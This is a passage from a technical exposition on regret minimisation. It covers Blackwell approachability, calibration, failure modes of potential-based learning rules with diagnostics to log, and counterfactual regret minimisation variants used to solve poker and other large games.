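Projecting onto the target set would be difficult here, so their algorithm uses the second test directly, following a method that Bernstein and Shimkin published in 2015. Let κ(p, ℓ) be the vector of all products of a coordinate of the loss ℓ and a coordinate of the decision p, followed by the coordinates of ℓ. The target set consists of the vectors κ(b(ℓ), ℓ), where b(ℓ) is the best decision against ℓ, and all their averages. At any point of this set, no affine map would have lowered the loss. The algorithm keeps a running sum U, which starts at 0, and does the following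 in each round.

1. Solve the zero-sum game with payoff U · κ(p, ℓ). This gives an optimal decision p_t for the player and an optimal loss ℓ* for the opponent.
2. Compute the target point s_t = κ(b(ℓ*), ℓ*).
3. Play p_t, observe the actual loss ℓ_t, and add κ(p_t, ℓ_t) − s_t to U.

Let V be the value of the game in step 1. Since p_t is optimal, U · κ(p_t, ℓ_t) is at most V for any loss ℓ_t. Since ℓ* is optimal for the opponent, U · s_t is at least V. So U · (κ(p_t, ℓ_t) − s_t) is at most 0, which is the Blackwell condition for the squared length of U. The length of U therefore grows at most in proportion to √n, and U/n is the difference between the average of the κ vectors and a point of the target set.

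To obtain the factor d, Anagnostides and colleagues first have to stretch the decision set into a rounder shape, which may itself take a lot of computation. The better dependence on d also has a limit. Regret of order √(nd ln d) is possible for probability distributions over d actions, so general convex sets are strictly harder.

### Calibration

The forecaster in the first example matched its average forecast to the frequency of rain by saying 0 or 1 every day after the first, and it may have been wrong on every one of those days. Calibration is a stricter goal. It requires that it rained on about 30% of the days on which the forecaster said 30%, and likewise for every other forecast it uses often.

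No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below ½, it always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one. A forecaster that randomises can succeed, and low internal regret is enough. Let the forecaster choose among 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and suffer the square loss. If it says i/N a total of m times and it rains on a share ρ of those occasions, then always replacing i/N by j/N would have saved

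m [(ρ − i/N)² − (ρ − j/N)²].

If the forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 60 of them, switching to 60% would have reduced the total squared loss by 100 × 0.3² = 9. A large gap between forecast and frequency therefore produces a large internal regret. If every per-round internal regret tends to zero, the long-run average squared gap, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each value, is at most (N + 1)/N². For forecasts in whole percentages (N = 100), this bound is about 0.01.

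This construction depends on the square loss. Under the absolute loss, if it rains on 60% of the days in question, the best replacement forecast is 100%, so low internal regret would push the forecaster away from the true frequency.

The construction requires computing a stationary distribution over all N + 1 forecasts in every round, which takes time polynomial in N. Abernethy and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm. Its running time for calibration to within ε is proportional to ln(1/ε), whereas earlier methods took time polynomial in 1/ε.

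### Equivalent problems

That algorithm comes from an equivalence between approachability and online linear optimisation. In online linear optimisation, a learner picks a point x_t from a bounded convex set K in each round, then sees a loss vector f_t and incurs loss f_t · x_t. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed point in K. Abernethy and colleagues show how to turn any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for the other.

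Approachability gives low regret when the payoff is the vector (f_t · x_t, −f_t) and the target set consists of all pairs (c, v) with c + v · x ≤ 0 for every x in K. The average payoff lies in this set exactly when the learner's average cost is no higher than that of any fixed point in K.

The other direction replaces the projection in Blackwell's strategy by a learning algorithm. Suppose that S is a closed convex cone, and consider the vectors θ of length at most 1 for which θ · z ≤ 0 for all z in S. The distance from any point v to S is the largest value of θ · v over these vectors. In each round, the learning algorithm proposes such a vector θ_t, and the player chooses an action that guarantees θ_t · g_t ≤ 0. The algorithm then receives θ_t · g_t as a gain. Low regret means that for every θ

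θ · (g_1 + … + g_n) ≤ (θ_1 · g_1 + … + θ_n · g_n) + regret ≤ regret.

The distance of the average payoff from S is therefore at most the regret divided by n. If S is bounded and not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that always equals 1. This turns S into a slice of a cone and changes distances by at most a constant factor.

Perchet shows that calibrated forecasts can also be used to build approachability strategies, so approachability, regret minimization and calibration can each be derived from the others. The player forecasts the opponent's next mixed action and plays the response that the second test provides. If the forecasts are calibrated, the opponent's action frequencies on the rounds with a given forecast are close to that forecast, so the average payoff on those rounds is close to S. Since S is convex, the overall average is also close to S. The conversion can be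 slow because the player may need a fine grid of possible forecasts.

Lee and colleagues add gradient equilibrium, a goal that Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2025. A learner achieves it if the average gradient of its losses, evaluated at its decisions, tends to 0. Suppose a forecaster announces an upper limit for each day's rainfall and wants the rain to exceed it on 10% of days. A suitable loss has gradient −0.9 on days when the rain exceeds the limit and 0.1 on the others. If the rain exceeds the limit on a share s of days, the average gradient is 0.1 − s, which is 0 exactly when s is 10%.

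A simple method is to raise the limit by 0.9η after each day on which the rain exceeds it and lower it by 0.1η after every other day, for some fixed η. The gradients then sum to the starting limit minus the current one, all divided by η. Rainfall is bounded and the method corrects limits that are too high or too low, so the limit stays bounded. The sum therefore stays bounded too, and the average gradient tends to 0.

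In approachability terms, the payoff is the negative gradient and the target is the point 0. Lee and colleagues prove that the half-space test is necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium. They also show how to convert algorithms for gradient equilibrium into low-regret algorithms, and vice versa, while preserving the error rate up to a constant. This equivalence holds for algorithms but not for individual sequences of decisions, which can achieve gradient equilibrium without low regret, or the reverse. The conversions also yield new methods. For example, gradient descent with a constant step becomes a low-regret algorithm that doesn't need to be given the number of rounds or a bound on the size of the losses.

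## How the method fails and how to detect it

Besides the Blackwell condition, Theorem 2.1 requires a smooth potential, weights taken from the potential's gradient at the true regret vector, and losses within a known range. Hart and Mas-Colell give four small examples in which a player satisfies the required inequality in every round but still misses its target because it measures progress in an unsuitable direction. Other failures come from errors in the regrets or losses.

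### Potentials with corners

If the potential is the largest regret, its gradient puts all the weight on the action with the largest regret, and the player follows fictitious play. Hart and Mas-Colell show how this can fail in a coordination game. Two players each choose action 1 or 2, and each gains 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The row player uses fictitious play and chooses action 2 when its regrets are tied. The column player always chooses the action that this rule does not pick, so the players never match. Each round adds 1 to the row player's regret for the action it did not choose and leaves the other regret unchanged. The two average regrets therefore sum to 1, so one of them is at least ½, and after 10,000 rounds the largest total regret is at least 5,000.

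The column player need not be hostile. Because the players never match, the row player has chosen action 2 more often whenever the column player has chosen action 1 more often. The column player's choices are then exactly those of fictitious play with ties broken in favour of action 1, so two players who both want to match can fail to do so forever.

The inner product is 0 in every round, because the gradient puts weight only on the chosen action, whose instantaneous regret is 0. But the potential rises by 1 in every second round. At the regret vector (1, 1), for example, the row player chooses action 2, so the gradient gives no weight to the first regret, and the vector moves to (2, 1). No finite C(r) limits such a rise, because the gradient changes abruptly at the tie.

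This failure appears in a log as probabilities that jump between 0 and 1 and a regret per round that levels off. A smooth potential prevents the failure. If the row player uses regret matching and the column player keeps choosing the action with the smaller regret, both expected regrets are only about 50 after 10,000 rounds.

The sum of the positive regrets also has corners, at the points where a regret changes sign. Its gradient gives equal probability to every action with positive regret. In the same coordination game, suppose the column player chooses action 1 when only the second regret is positive, and action 2 otherwise. The table shows the expected regrets, starting from the vector (0, 1), where the potential is 1.

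| Round | Row player's probabilities | Column player | r_t | R_t | Inner product | Φ(R_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (½, ½) | 2 | (−½, ½) | (½, 1½) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (½, ½) | 2 | (−½, ½) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |

Every three rounds, the first regret returns to 0 and the second grows by 1, so the regret per round tends to ⅓. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the average regrets also stay away from the target when the row player draws its actions at random.

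The guarantee weakens gradually as the exponent p falls from 2 towards 1. With losses between 0 and 1, D'Orazio and colleagues bound the expected regret by (n(N − 1))^{1/p}. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 for p = 2, about 464 for p = 1.5 and about 4,330 for p = 1.1.

### Directions that do not come from a potential

A direction can change smoothly from point to point and still not be the gradient of any function. In Hart and Mas-Colell's example, a player wants its average payoff, a point x in the plane, to approach the origin. Blackwell's strategy would use x itself as the direction. The player instead uses

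Λ(x) = (x₁ + αx₂, x₂ − αx₁),

which turns x clockwise by a fixed angle and stretches it slightly. The game has four actions on each side. For every direction, the player has a mixed action that keeps the inner product at or below 0. The opponent, however, has a reply whose expected payoff is perpendicular to the direction, a quarter-turn counterclockwise from it.

With α = 1 and an average payoff of (0.4, 0.2), the direction is (0.6, −0.2), and the opponent's reply gives the expected payoff (0.25, 0.75). Its inner product with the direction is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, as required. But its inner product with the average payoff is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, so this payoff moves the average away from the origin.

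The average payoff therefore circles the origin instead of approaching it. In the long run, its distance from the origin is at least α/√(2(1 + α²)), which is 0.5 for α = 1. Even for α = 0.1, which turns the direction by less than 6°, this lower bound is about 0.07.

No potential exists for this direction. On a clockwise loop around the origin, the direction always has a component along the path, so a function with this gradient would increase all the way around. That is impossible, because the function must return to its starting value at the end of the loop. Hart and Mas-Colell say that a counterexample for regrets needs more than two actions, but they do not construct one.

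This fault can arise when someone adjusts the weights by hand, for instance by multiplying each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the other experts' regrets. The safest repair is to write down a potential and differentiate it to get the weights. Another is to make each expert's weight a continuous function of that expert's regret alone, positive for positive regrets and 0 otherwise. The function may differ between experts and need not increase with the regret. The sum of the integrals of these functions is then a potential.

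### Directions that ignore a regret

In Hart and Mas-Colell's fourth example, a single player has two actions. The first always gives a payoff of 0 and the second always gives a payoff of 1. Suppose the player uses the direction (1, 0) everywhere, so the potential is the regret towards the first action. If the player always chooses the first action, the cumulative regret vector changes by (0, 1) each round. The inner product of this change with the direction is 0, so the potential stays constant while the regret towards the second action grows by 1 per round.

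Ruling this out requires the inner product of the weights and the regret vector to be positive whenever some regret is positive. In a repeated game, the player's next mixed action must then be one that would have earned more against the opponent's past actions than the player actually earned, though it need not be the best reply to them.

Rounding can create the same fault. In standard double-precision arithmetic, e^{−x} becomes 0 once x exceeds about 745. If a program updates exponential weights by multiplication, a weight that reaches 0 stays at 0, even if the expert later becomes the best. The program can avoid this by storing cumulative losses and subtracting the smallest from each before computing the exponentials.

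A flat potential combined with a growing regret reveals the problem, since a valid potential limits every regret.

### When the condition holds only approximately

If the inner product in round t is at most ε_t instead of 0, the bound on the potential grows by ε_1 + … + ε_n, because the first-order term that the proof of Theorem 2.1 drops can now be as large as ε_t.

Such violations arise when the forecaster computes its weights w̃ from estimated or outdated regrets instead of the true ones. Let w be the correct gradient. The forecaster's prediction satisfies w̃ · r_t ≤ 0, because it is the average for the weights w̃. For losses between 0 and 1, therefore,

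w · r_t = w̃ · r_t + (w − w̃) · r_t ≤ Σ |w_i − w̃_i|.

D'Orazio and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers internal regret and has an additional factor of 2.

Suppose a forecaster using regret matching always uses regrets that are one round old. Each regret is then off by at most 1 and each weight by at most 2, so ε_t is at most 2N. The potential after n rounds is at most nN + 2nN, so the regret is at most √(3nN). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 141 to 245.

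*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* distinguishes errors in the total regrets from errors in the average regrets. If the estimated regret vector is always within distance δ of the true one and losses lie between 0 and 1, regret matching has a regret of at most

√(nN + 2n√N δ),

which still grows like √n. If instead the estimated average regrets are within δ of the true averages, the error in the total can grow in proportion to t, and the bound becomes

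√(nN + 2n²√N δ).

This grows linearly with n. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 316 for exact regrets, about 645 for an error of 5 in the total, and about 2,530 for an error of 0.01 in the average.

Linear regret can occur in the second case. Suppose action A always loses 0, action B always loses 1, and the estimator returns zero for every average regret up to 0.01. When no estimate is positive, the player gives both actions equal probability. With exact regrets, the player would lose ½ in the first round and nothing afterwards. With the estimator, the player returns to equal probabilities whenever its average regret falls to 0.01, so its regret is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing.

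The typical symptom is a learning curve that first follows the exact algorithm's curve and then flattens. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* shows this in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, using regression trees to estimate the regrets. With smaller trees, progress stopped at a higher error. With the largest tree, the algorithm kept pace with the exact version for all 100,000 iterations.

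More accurate estimates fix the problem directly, but the choice of potential also matters. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compared polynomial and exponential weights in Leduc hold'em and in goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. Polynomial weights did better when the estimation error was small, but exponential weights could do better when it was large.

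Sometimes the condition holds exactly in most rounds and fails completely in a few. For Blackwell's projection strategy, Lee and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of √(1 + 2m) when the condition fails in m rounds. The rate is unchanged if m is fixed, but the bound no longer tends to zero if the condition fails in a constant share of rounds.

Regret matching has a better bound when violations of the condition are rare. A round that violates it lengthens the vector of positive regrets by at most the length of r_t, which is at most √N. After n rounds with m violations, the regret is therefore at most √(nN) + m√N. With two experts, 10,000 rounds and 100 violations, this bound is about 283, whereas multiplying √(nN) by the factor √201 gives about 2,005.

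Lee and colleagues need this tolerance because, in gradient equilibrium, the inequality may fail until the learner's decision is larger than some unknown threshold h. If the learner uses a decision of size t in round t, the inequality fails in at most ⌈h⌉ rounds. If it uses size 2^t, the inequality fails in at most ⌈log₂ h⌉ rounds. For h = 1,000, this lowers the limit from 1,000 failures to 10.

The learner can also check the sign of the inner product after every round and restart its approachability algorithm when the check fails. The rounds before the last restart then affect the distance from the target only through their own payoffs. Suppose payoffs have length at most 1 and the check fails in each of the first 1,000 rounds but never again. After a million rounds, the bound on the distance is 0.003 with restarts and 0.089 without. Restarts help less if failures keep occurring.

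### Losses outside the assumed range

The curvature term contains squared instantaneous regrets. If losses lie in an interval of length B instead of 1, this term grows by a factor of B². For exponential weights, the Hoeffding bound becomes

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + nηB²/8.

If the forecaster divides η by B, its bound grows only in proportion to B. Regret matching's bound also grows only in proportion to B, without any adjustment. The table gives the bounds for 10 experts and 1,000 rounds.

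| Length of the interval | Exponential, η set for length 1 | Exponential, η set correctly | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 68 | 200 |
| 5 | 441 | 170 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,713 | 339 | 1,000 |

Setting the learning rate for too small a loss range can increase the actual regret, not just weaken the proven bound. If losses go up to 10 and the forecaster keeps the learning rate for losses up to 1, the alternating teams of Gravin, Peres and Sivan produce a regret of about 1,480 in 1,000 rounds.

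Losses with absolute value at most U lie in an interval of length 2U. It is easy to use U as the length by mistake, which makes the curvature term a quarter of its correct size. D'Orazio and colleagues first assumed rewards between 0 and U and obtained a curvature term with U². In their later analysis, they allowed rewards between −U and U, and the U² became 4U².

The multilinear forecaster can fail completely because it multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the expert's loss. With η = 0.4 and ℓ = 3, this factor is −0.2, which makes the weight negative.

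The forecaster can rescale the losses if it knows their range, or switch to regret matching or NormalHedge if it does not. It can also clip extreme losses, but the guarantee then applies only to the sequence of losses after clipping.

### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

A driver who takes one route learns nothing about the travel time on the others. In this setting, known as the bandit problem, the player sees only the loss of the chosen action and so cannot compute r_t. A common remedy is to estimate the loss ℓ_i of an action that has probability p_i as ℓ_i/p_i if the player chooses it and as 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, but its mean square is ℓ_i²/p_i. For a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.01, the estimate is usually 0 and occasionally 100, with a variance of 99.

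Exponential weights cope well with this variance. Since e^{−x} ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0, the curvature term in each round is at most η/2 times the sum of p_i times the squared estimate for action i. The factor p_i cancels the division by p_i, so the expected sum is Σ ℓ_i², which is at most N. Against an opponent that fixes the losses in advance, the expected regret is therefore at most

(ln N)/η + nηN/2,

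or √(2nN ln N) with the best η. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 679, compared with 107 when the player sees all losses.

For regret matching, the curvature term is an unweighted sum of squares, so no factor p_i cancels the 1/p_i. Actions without positive regret get probability 0, so the player never sees their losses. The player therefore has to explore, for example by choosing an action uniformly at random in a fraction γ of rounds. Exploration can increase regret by as much as γn, while the potential can grow by about N²/γ per round. Choosing γ to balance these two effects gives a regret bound of order n^{2/3} instead of √n.

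*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) deals with this variance in a harder problem. The player wants both low static regret, measured against the best fixed action, and low dynamic regret, measured against the best action in each round. The losses change at most S − 1 times. The best possible rates are √(nN) for static regret alone and √(SnN) for dynamic regret alone, but they seem to require different amounts of exploration. Ignoring constants, a player with two actions, a million rounds and S = 100 should explore in about 1% of rounds for low dynamic regret, but only about 0.1% for low static regret.

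Qian and Wei's solution relies on the fact that the gains from exploration can offset its losses. If a rarely played action becomes good, a player that explores more finds it sooner and gains on every fixed action that was better before. If none does, exploring less does no harm. The algorithm divides the game into blocks and uses approachability to choose between light and heavy exploration in each block. Its regret vector has N + 1 entries, one for each fixed action and one for dynamic regret.

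The player can estimate the possible gains only in blocks with heavy exploration, so it has to divide these estimates by the probability of choosing such a block, which can make them too large for standard regret bounds. The bound for the update rule contains the term 2ηθv̂², where v̂ is an estimated entry of the regret vector and θ is its weight. If ηθ|v̂| is at most 1/6, this term is at most |v̂|/3. In a simplified example with two actions, the algorithm counts only a third of the estimated gain and uses the rest to offset this term. The full algorithm also caps the estimated loss from exploration and explores heavily in each block with probability at least 1/√S.

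If S is known and the losses are noiseless and fixed in advance, the algorithm achieves both rates up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability. An opponent that reacts to the player can prevent this by making an action bad again as soon as the player discovers it has become good. Qian and Wei prove that against such an opponent, an algorithm with static regret of order √n must have dynamic regret of order at least S√n.

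### What to log

In Hart and Mas-Colell's four examples, the inner product is 0 in every round, so a program that logs only the inner product would not detect a problem. Three other quantities are easy to record.

| Quantity in each round | Expected value | Likely cause if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t | 0 for randomised play, at most 0 for averaged advice | Estimated or outdated regrets, or an error in the weights |
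| Rise in Φ minus the inner product | At most ½C(r_t) | A corner in the potential, or an error in its gradient |
| Largest absolute value of r_{i,t} | At most the assumed range | Losses out of range, or division by a small probability |
| Largest regret divided by √t | Bounded | An unsuitable direction, a fixed η, or a constant error in the average regrets |

For randomised play, the program should compute r_t from the expected loss, not from the loss of the action drawn. It should also compute C from the actual values of r_t, because a limit based on the assumed range would make it impossible to tell errors in the potential from losses that are too large.

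Checking the inner product only for the actual outcome can miss a violation. In round 3 of the weather example, suppose a programming error makes the forecaster use the regrets from round 1, (0.3, −0.3), instead of the current regrets, (0.3, 0.1). It then puts all its weight on A and predicts 0.6. If it rains, the step is (0, −0.4) and the inner product is −0.08, so the log looks normal. If it stays dry, the step is (0, 0.4) and the inner product is +0.08, which violates the condition. Checking the inner product for both outcomes before predicting reveals the error whether or not it rains.

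On the dry day, the potential rises by 0.24, from 0.10 to 0.34. Subtracting the inner product of 0.08 leaves 0.16, which is exactly ½C(r_t). The potential is therefore correct, and the error is in the weights.

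## Regret matching in the solution of large games

The best-known practical use of a potential-based rule is computing strategies for large two-player games such as poker. Two copies of regret matching, or a close variant, play each other for many rounds. If both keep their regret low, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

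### From low regret to equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, let x and y be the mixed actions of the row player and the column player, and let x · Ay be the row player's expected winnings, where A is the table of payoffs. After n rounds, the row player's regret is

max_x Σ x · Ay_t − Σ x_t · Ay_t,

and the column player's regret is

Σ x_t · Ay_t − min_y Σ x_t · Ay.

When we add the two, the sum Σ x_t · Ay_t cancels. Dividing by n leaves

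max_x x · Aȳ − min_y x̄ · Ay = (row player's regret + column player's regret)/n,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all rounds. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, use the left-hand side, called the duality gap, to measure the distance from equilibrium. The value V of the game lies between its two terms. Against any opponent, x̄ therefore wins at least V minus the gap, and ȳ loses at most V plus the gap. If each player has N actions, payoffs lie in an interval of length 1 and both players use regret matching, the gap is at most 2√(N/n). Researchers often report half the gap, called the exploitability.

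This equation concerns only the averages. The current mixed actions x_n and y_n can keep cycling while the averages settle down.

### One learner at each decision point

A complete plan for poker specifies what to do for every combination of cards and bets that a player can see. In principle, regret matching could treat each complete plan as one action, but there are far too many plans. Even the six-card game Leduc hold'em has 288 decision points and more than 10⁸⁶ plans, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues note in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015).

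Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which uses a separate small learner at each decision point.

1. For every action at every decision point, compute the counterfactual value. This is the expected payoff if the player had deliberately played to reach that point, took the action and then followed its current strategy. It includes the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead there.
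2. Subtract the value of the current mixed action from each action's value, and add the result to the regret vector of that decision point.
3. Use regret matching to set the new probabilities at each point.

Suppose a player can fold, which pays 1, or continue. After continuing, the player can call, which pays 4, or raise, which pays 0. If the player currently chooses every action with probability ½, continuing is worth 2 and the whole strategy is worth 1.5. The local regrets are 0.5 for continuing and 2 for calling. The best plan, continuing and then calling, pays 4, which exceeds the value of the current strategy by 2.5, the sum of the two local regrets.

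In general, the regret towards any fixed strategy is a weighted sum of local regrets. The weight of a decision point is the probability that the player's own choices under the fixed strategy lead there, so it never exceeds 1. Write R_I for the largest regret at decision point I. With M decision points, at most N actions at each, and payoffs in an interval of length 1,

regret ≤ Σ_I max(R_I, 0) ≤ M√(nN).

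Each learner satisfies the Blackwell condition for its own potential, so the memory CFR needs grows with the number of decision points rather than the number of plans. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² states, about 100 times more than earlier methods could handle.

### Regret matching plus

In 2014, Oskari Tammelin proposed a variant called regret matching plus. It replaces the regret vector with a vector Q that starts at zero and follows the rule

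Q_{i,t} = (Q_{i,t−1} + r_{i,t})₊,

so any total that falls below zero returns to zero at once. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to Q_{i,t−1}. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, prove that the regret bound survives. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof takes three lines.

1. Since Q_{i,t} ≥ Q_{i,t−1} + r_{i,t}, adding up the rounds gives Q_{i,n} ≥ R_{i,n}.
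2. Since the probabilities are proportional to Q_{t−1}, the Blackwell condition holds with equality: Σ Q_{i,t−1} r_{i,t} = 0.
3. Therefore Σ Q_{i,t}² ≤ Σ (Q_{i,t−1} + r_{i,t})² = Σ Q_{i,t−1}² + Σ r_{i,t}² ≤ Σ Q_{i,t−1}² + N.

After n rounds the sum of squares is at most nN, so no entry of Q_n, and hence no regret, exceeds √(nN).

The reset matters when the best action changes. Suppose action A loses 0 and action B loses 1 for 1,000 rounds, and then they swap. At the swap, ordinary regret matching has a regret of −999.5 towards B, so it keeps playing A and loses 1 in each of the next 1,000 rounds. Regret matching plus has Q = (0.5, 0) at the swap. It loses 1 in the next round and ⅓ in the one after, then plays only B. Tammelin and colleagues prove that its regret is at most k√(nN) against a sequence of actions that switches up to k − 1 times, while ordinary regret matching can have linear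 regret against a sequence with a single switch.

CFR+ uses this rule at every decision point. The two players also update in turn instead of simultaneously, and the average strategy gives round t a weight proportional to t. The next table shows how many rounds CFR and CFR+ needed in matrix games. The first row is for a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, and the other rows are averages over ten random games with 1,000 actions per player.

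| Game | Target exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 10⁻³ | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games | 10⁻³ | 510 | 83 |
| Random games | 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| Random games | 10⁻⁶ | more than 10,000 | 4,836 |

These comparisons change several components at once, but Tammelin and colleagues tested the components separately in Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game. Regret matching plus alone improved on CFR, and adding the weighted average improved the results further. The same weighting makes the results worse with ordinary regret matching.

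### Heads-up limit hold'em

Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if equivalent combinations of suits count as one. The largest simplified version previously solved, in 2012, had 3.8 × 10¹⁰. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The run took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, and the stored values took up 10.9 terabytes of disk after compression.

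The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. To judge whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues considered someone who plays the best possible counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. Luck alone varies the result of a hand by about 5 big blinds, so even after all those hands, an average win of 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand could not be distinguished from zero with 95% confidence. They therefore called the game "essentially weakly solved". They also found that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand under optimal play.

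The theory did not predict this success. For CFR+ with three actions per decision point, Tammelin and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees only that the distance from equilibrium after 1,579 rounds is at most about 10¹² times the range of the payoffs. Also, the theorem covers the players' average strategy, whereas Bowling and colleagues published the current strategy. They skipped the averaging because they had observed that the current strategies in CFR+ regularly approach equilibrium.

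Games that let players choose their bet sizes are larger still. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* cites a figure of 8.2 × 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of play for a competition version of no-limit hold'em. Programs for such games usually group similar situations, which amounts to estimating regrets with a coarse table.

### Predicting the next regret vector

When two learners play each other, their strategies often change slowly, so the last regret vector is a reasonable guess of the next one. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) uses this guess in predictive regret matching plus. The guess v_t for the regret vector r_t is usually r_{t−1}. The player chooses its actions with probabilities proportional to (Q_{t−1} + v_t)₊, then updates Q with the true r_t as before.

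The player thus satisfies the Blackwell condition at the guessed position, not at its actual position. If Q_{t−1} + v_t has no negative entry, then (Q_{t−1} + v_t) · r_t = 0, and so

Q_{t−1} · r_t = −v_t · r_t.

A guess that points in roughly the right direction makes the inner product negative, while a guess in the wrong direction violates the condition. Inserting this into the third line of the earlier proof shows that the sum of squares changes by at most

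‖r_t − v_t‖² − ‖v_t‖².

Accurate guesses therefore keep the potential from growing. For the general case, Farina and colleagues prove that the regret is at most √(2 Σ ‖r_t − v_t‖²).

They found the method through the equivalence between approachability and online linear optimisation, in which a learning algorithm chooses the direction for each round. Follow-the-regularised-leader, which sums all past losses and adds a penalty on large decisions, produces regret matching. Online mirror descent, which moves step by step from its last position and returns to the permitted set after each step, produces regret matching plus. Both algorithms have a step size, but here it only changes the length of the direction vector, which the player discards by normalising. Existing predictive versions of the two algorithms then gave predictive versions of regret matching.

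Farina and colleagues tested predictive CFR+ on 18 games against CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR. The last two are variants of CFR that give less weight to old regrets.

| Game | Result for predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|
| Battleship, pursuit-evasion | Ahead by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude after 500 rounds, and by about 10 after 2,000 |
| Goofspiel | Ahead by half an order to one order of magnitude |
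| Kuhn poker | Fastest |
| Liar's dice | About level with discounted CFR |
| Leduc hold'em | Slightly faster than CFR+, slower than discounted CFR |
| Last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand | About level with CFR+, slower than discounted CFR |

The advantage was larger when the guesses were more accurate. In battleship and pursuit-evasion, the guesses quickly became extremely accurate. In goofspiel the average error was around 10⁻⁵, and in the no-limit hand it was around 10⁻³. Predictive CFR+ averaged strategies with weights proportional to t², while CFR+ used weights proportional to t. When CFR+ also used t², it became slightly faster than the predictive version in Leduc hold'em and the no-limit hand, but slower than before in most of the other games.

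### Why these rules do well in practice

Other methods have better worst-case guarantees than regret matching. With N actions, exponential weights guarantee regret of at most √((n/2) ln N) after n rounds, compared with √(nN) for regret matching. Several methods, some known since the early 2000s, guarantee a gap that shrinks like 1/n, whereas regret matching guarantees only 1/√n. Yet Farina and colleagues report that CFR+ repeatedly performed well against the 1/n methods, and that regret matching plus outperformed standard algorithms whose bounds grow more slowly with N.

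CFR applies regret matching separately at each decision point, where limit poker offers at most three actions. For N = 3, the bound for regret matching is only about 2.3 times the bound for exponential weights. Both are worst-case bounds, and in self-play the opponent is another learner that changes its strategy gradually rather than one that tries to maximise the learner's regret.

The best-supported explanation is that regret matching is unaffected by the scale of the values, because multiplying all regrets by a positive constant doesn't change its probabilities. Counterfactual values are multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to a decision point, so they can be a million times smaller at one point than at another. Exponential weights are sensitive to this difference. With three actions, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, their tuned learning rate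 is about 0.03. If they use this rate at a decision point where the values differ by at most 10⁻⁶, the weights still differ by less than 0.03% after 10,000 rounds.

Regret matching plus also adjusts its own step size. Write S for the sum of the entries of Q_{t−1}, and p_t for the player's probabilities, so that Q_{t−1} = S p_t. The update then becomes

Q_t = S (p_t + r_t/S)₊.

The player adds r_t/S to its probabilities, sets negative entries to zero and rescales. This is close to gradient descent with step size 1/S, where S tends to be larger when the player has accumulated more regret.

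Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving gradient descent a step size that depends on how wrong its past predictions were. On six benchmark games, the resulting algorithm did about as well as the best variants of regret matching. This suggests that the automatic step size matters more than the particular form of regret matching. Smoothness does not seem to help in practice. A smoothed variant of regret matching guarantees a gap of order 1/n, but its inventors found that the smoothing made it slower on benchmarks.

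### Slow and unstable cases

Predictive regret matching plus can be slow even in a game with three actions per player. Zhang and colleagues use a game with payoff rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1). In numerical tests, the gap shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n when both players update simultaneously.

They trace the problem to the length of Q. Without prediction, this length never decreases, because Q_t is at least Q_{t−1} + r_t in every entry and Q_{t−1} · r_t = 0, which makes Q_t · Q_{t−1} at least ‖Q_{t−1}‖². With prediction, the length can decrease. If r_t and v_t are the same vector r, the formula for the change in the sum of squares gives −‖r‖². A shorter Q means a larger step size, so the player's strategy can jump in ways that raise the opponent's regret but not the player's own.

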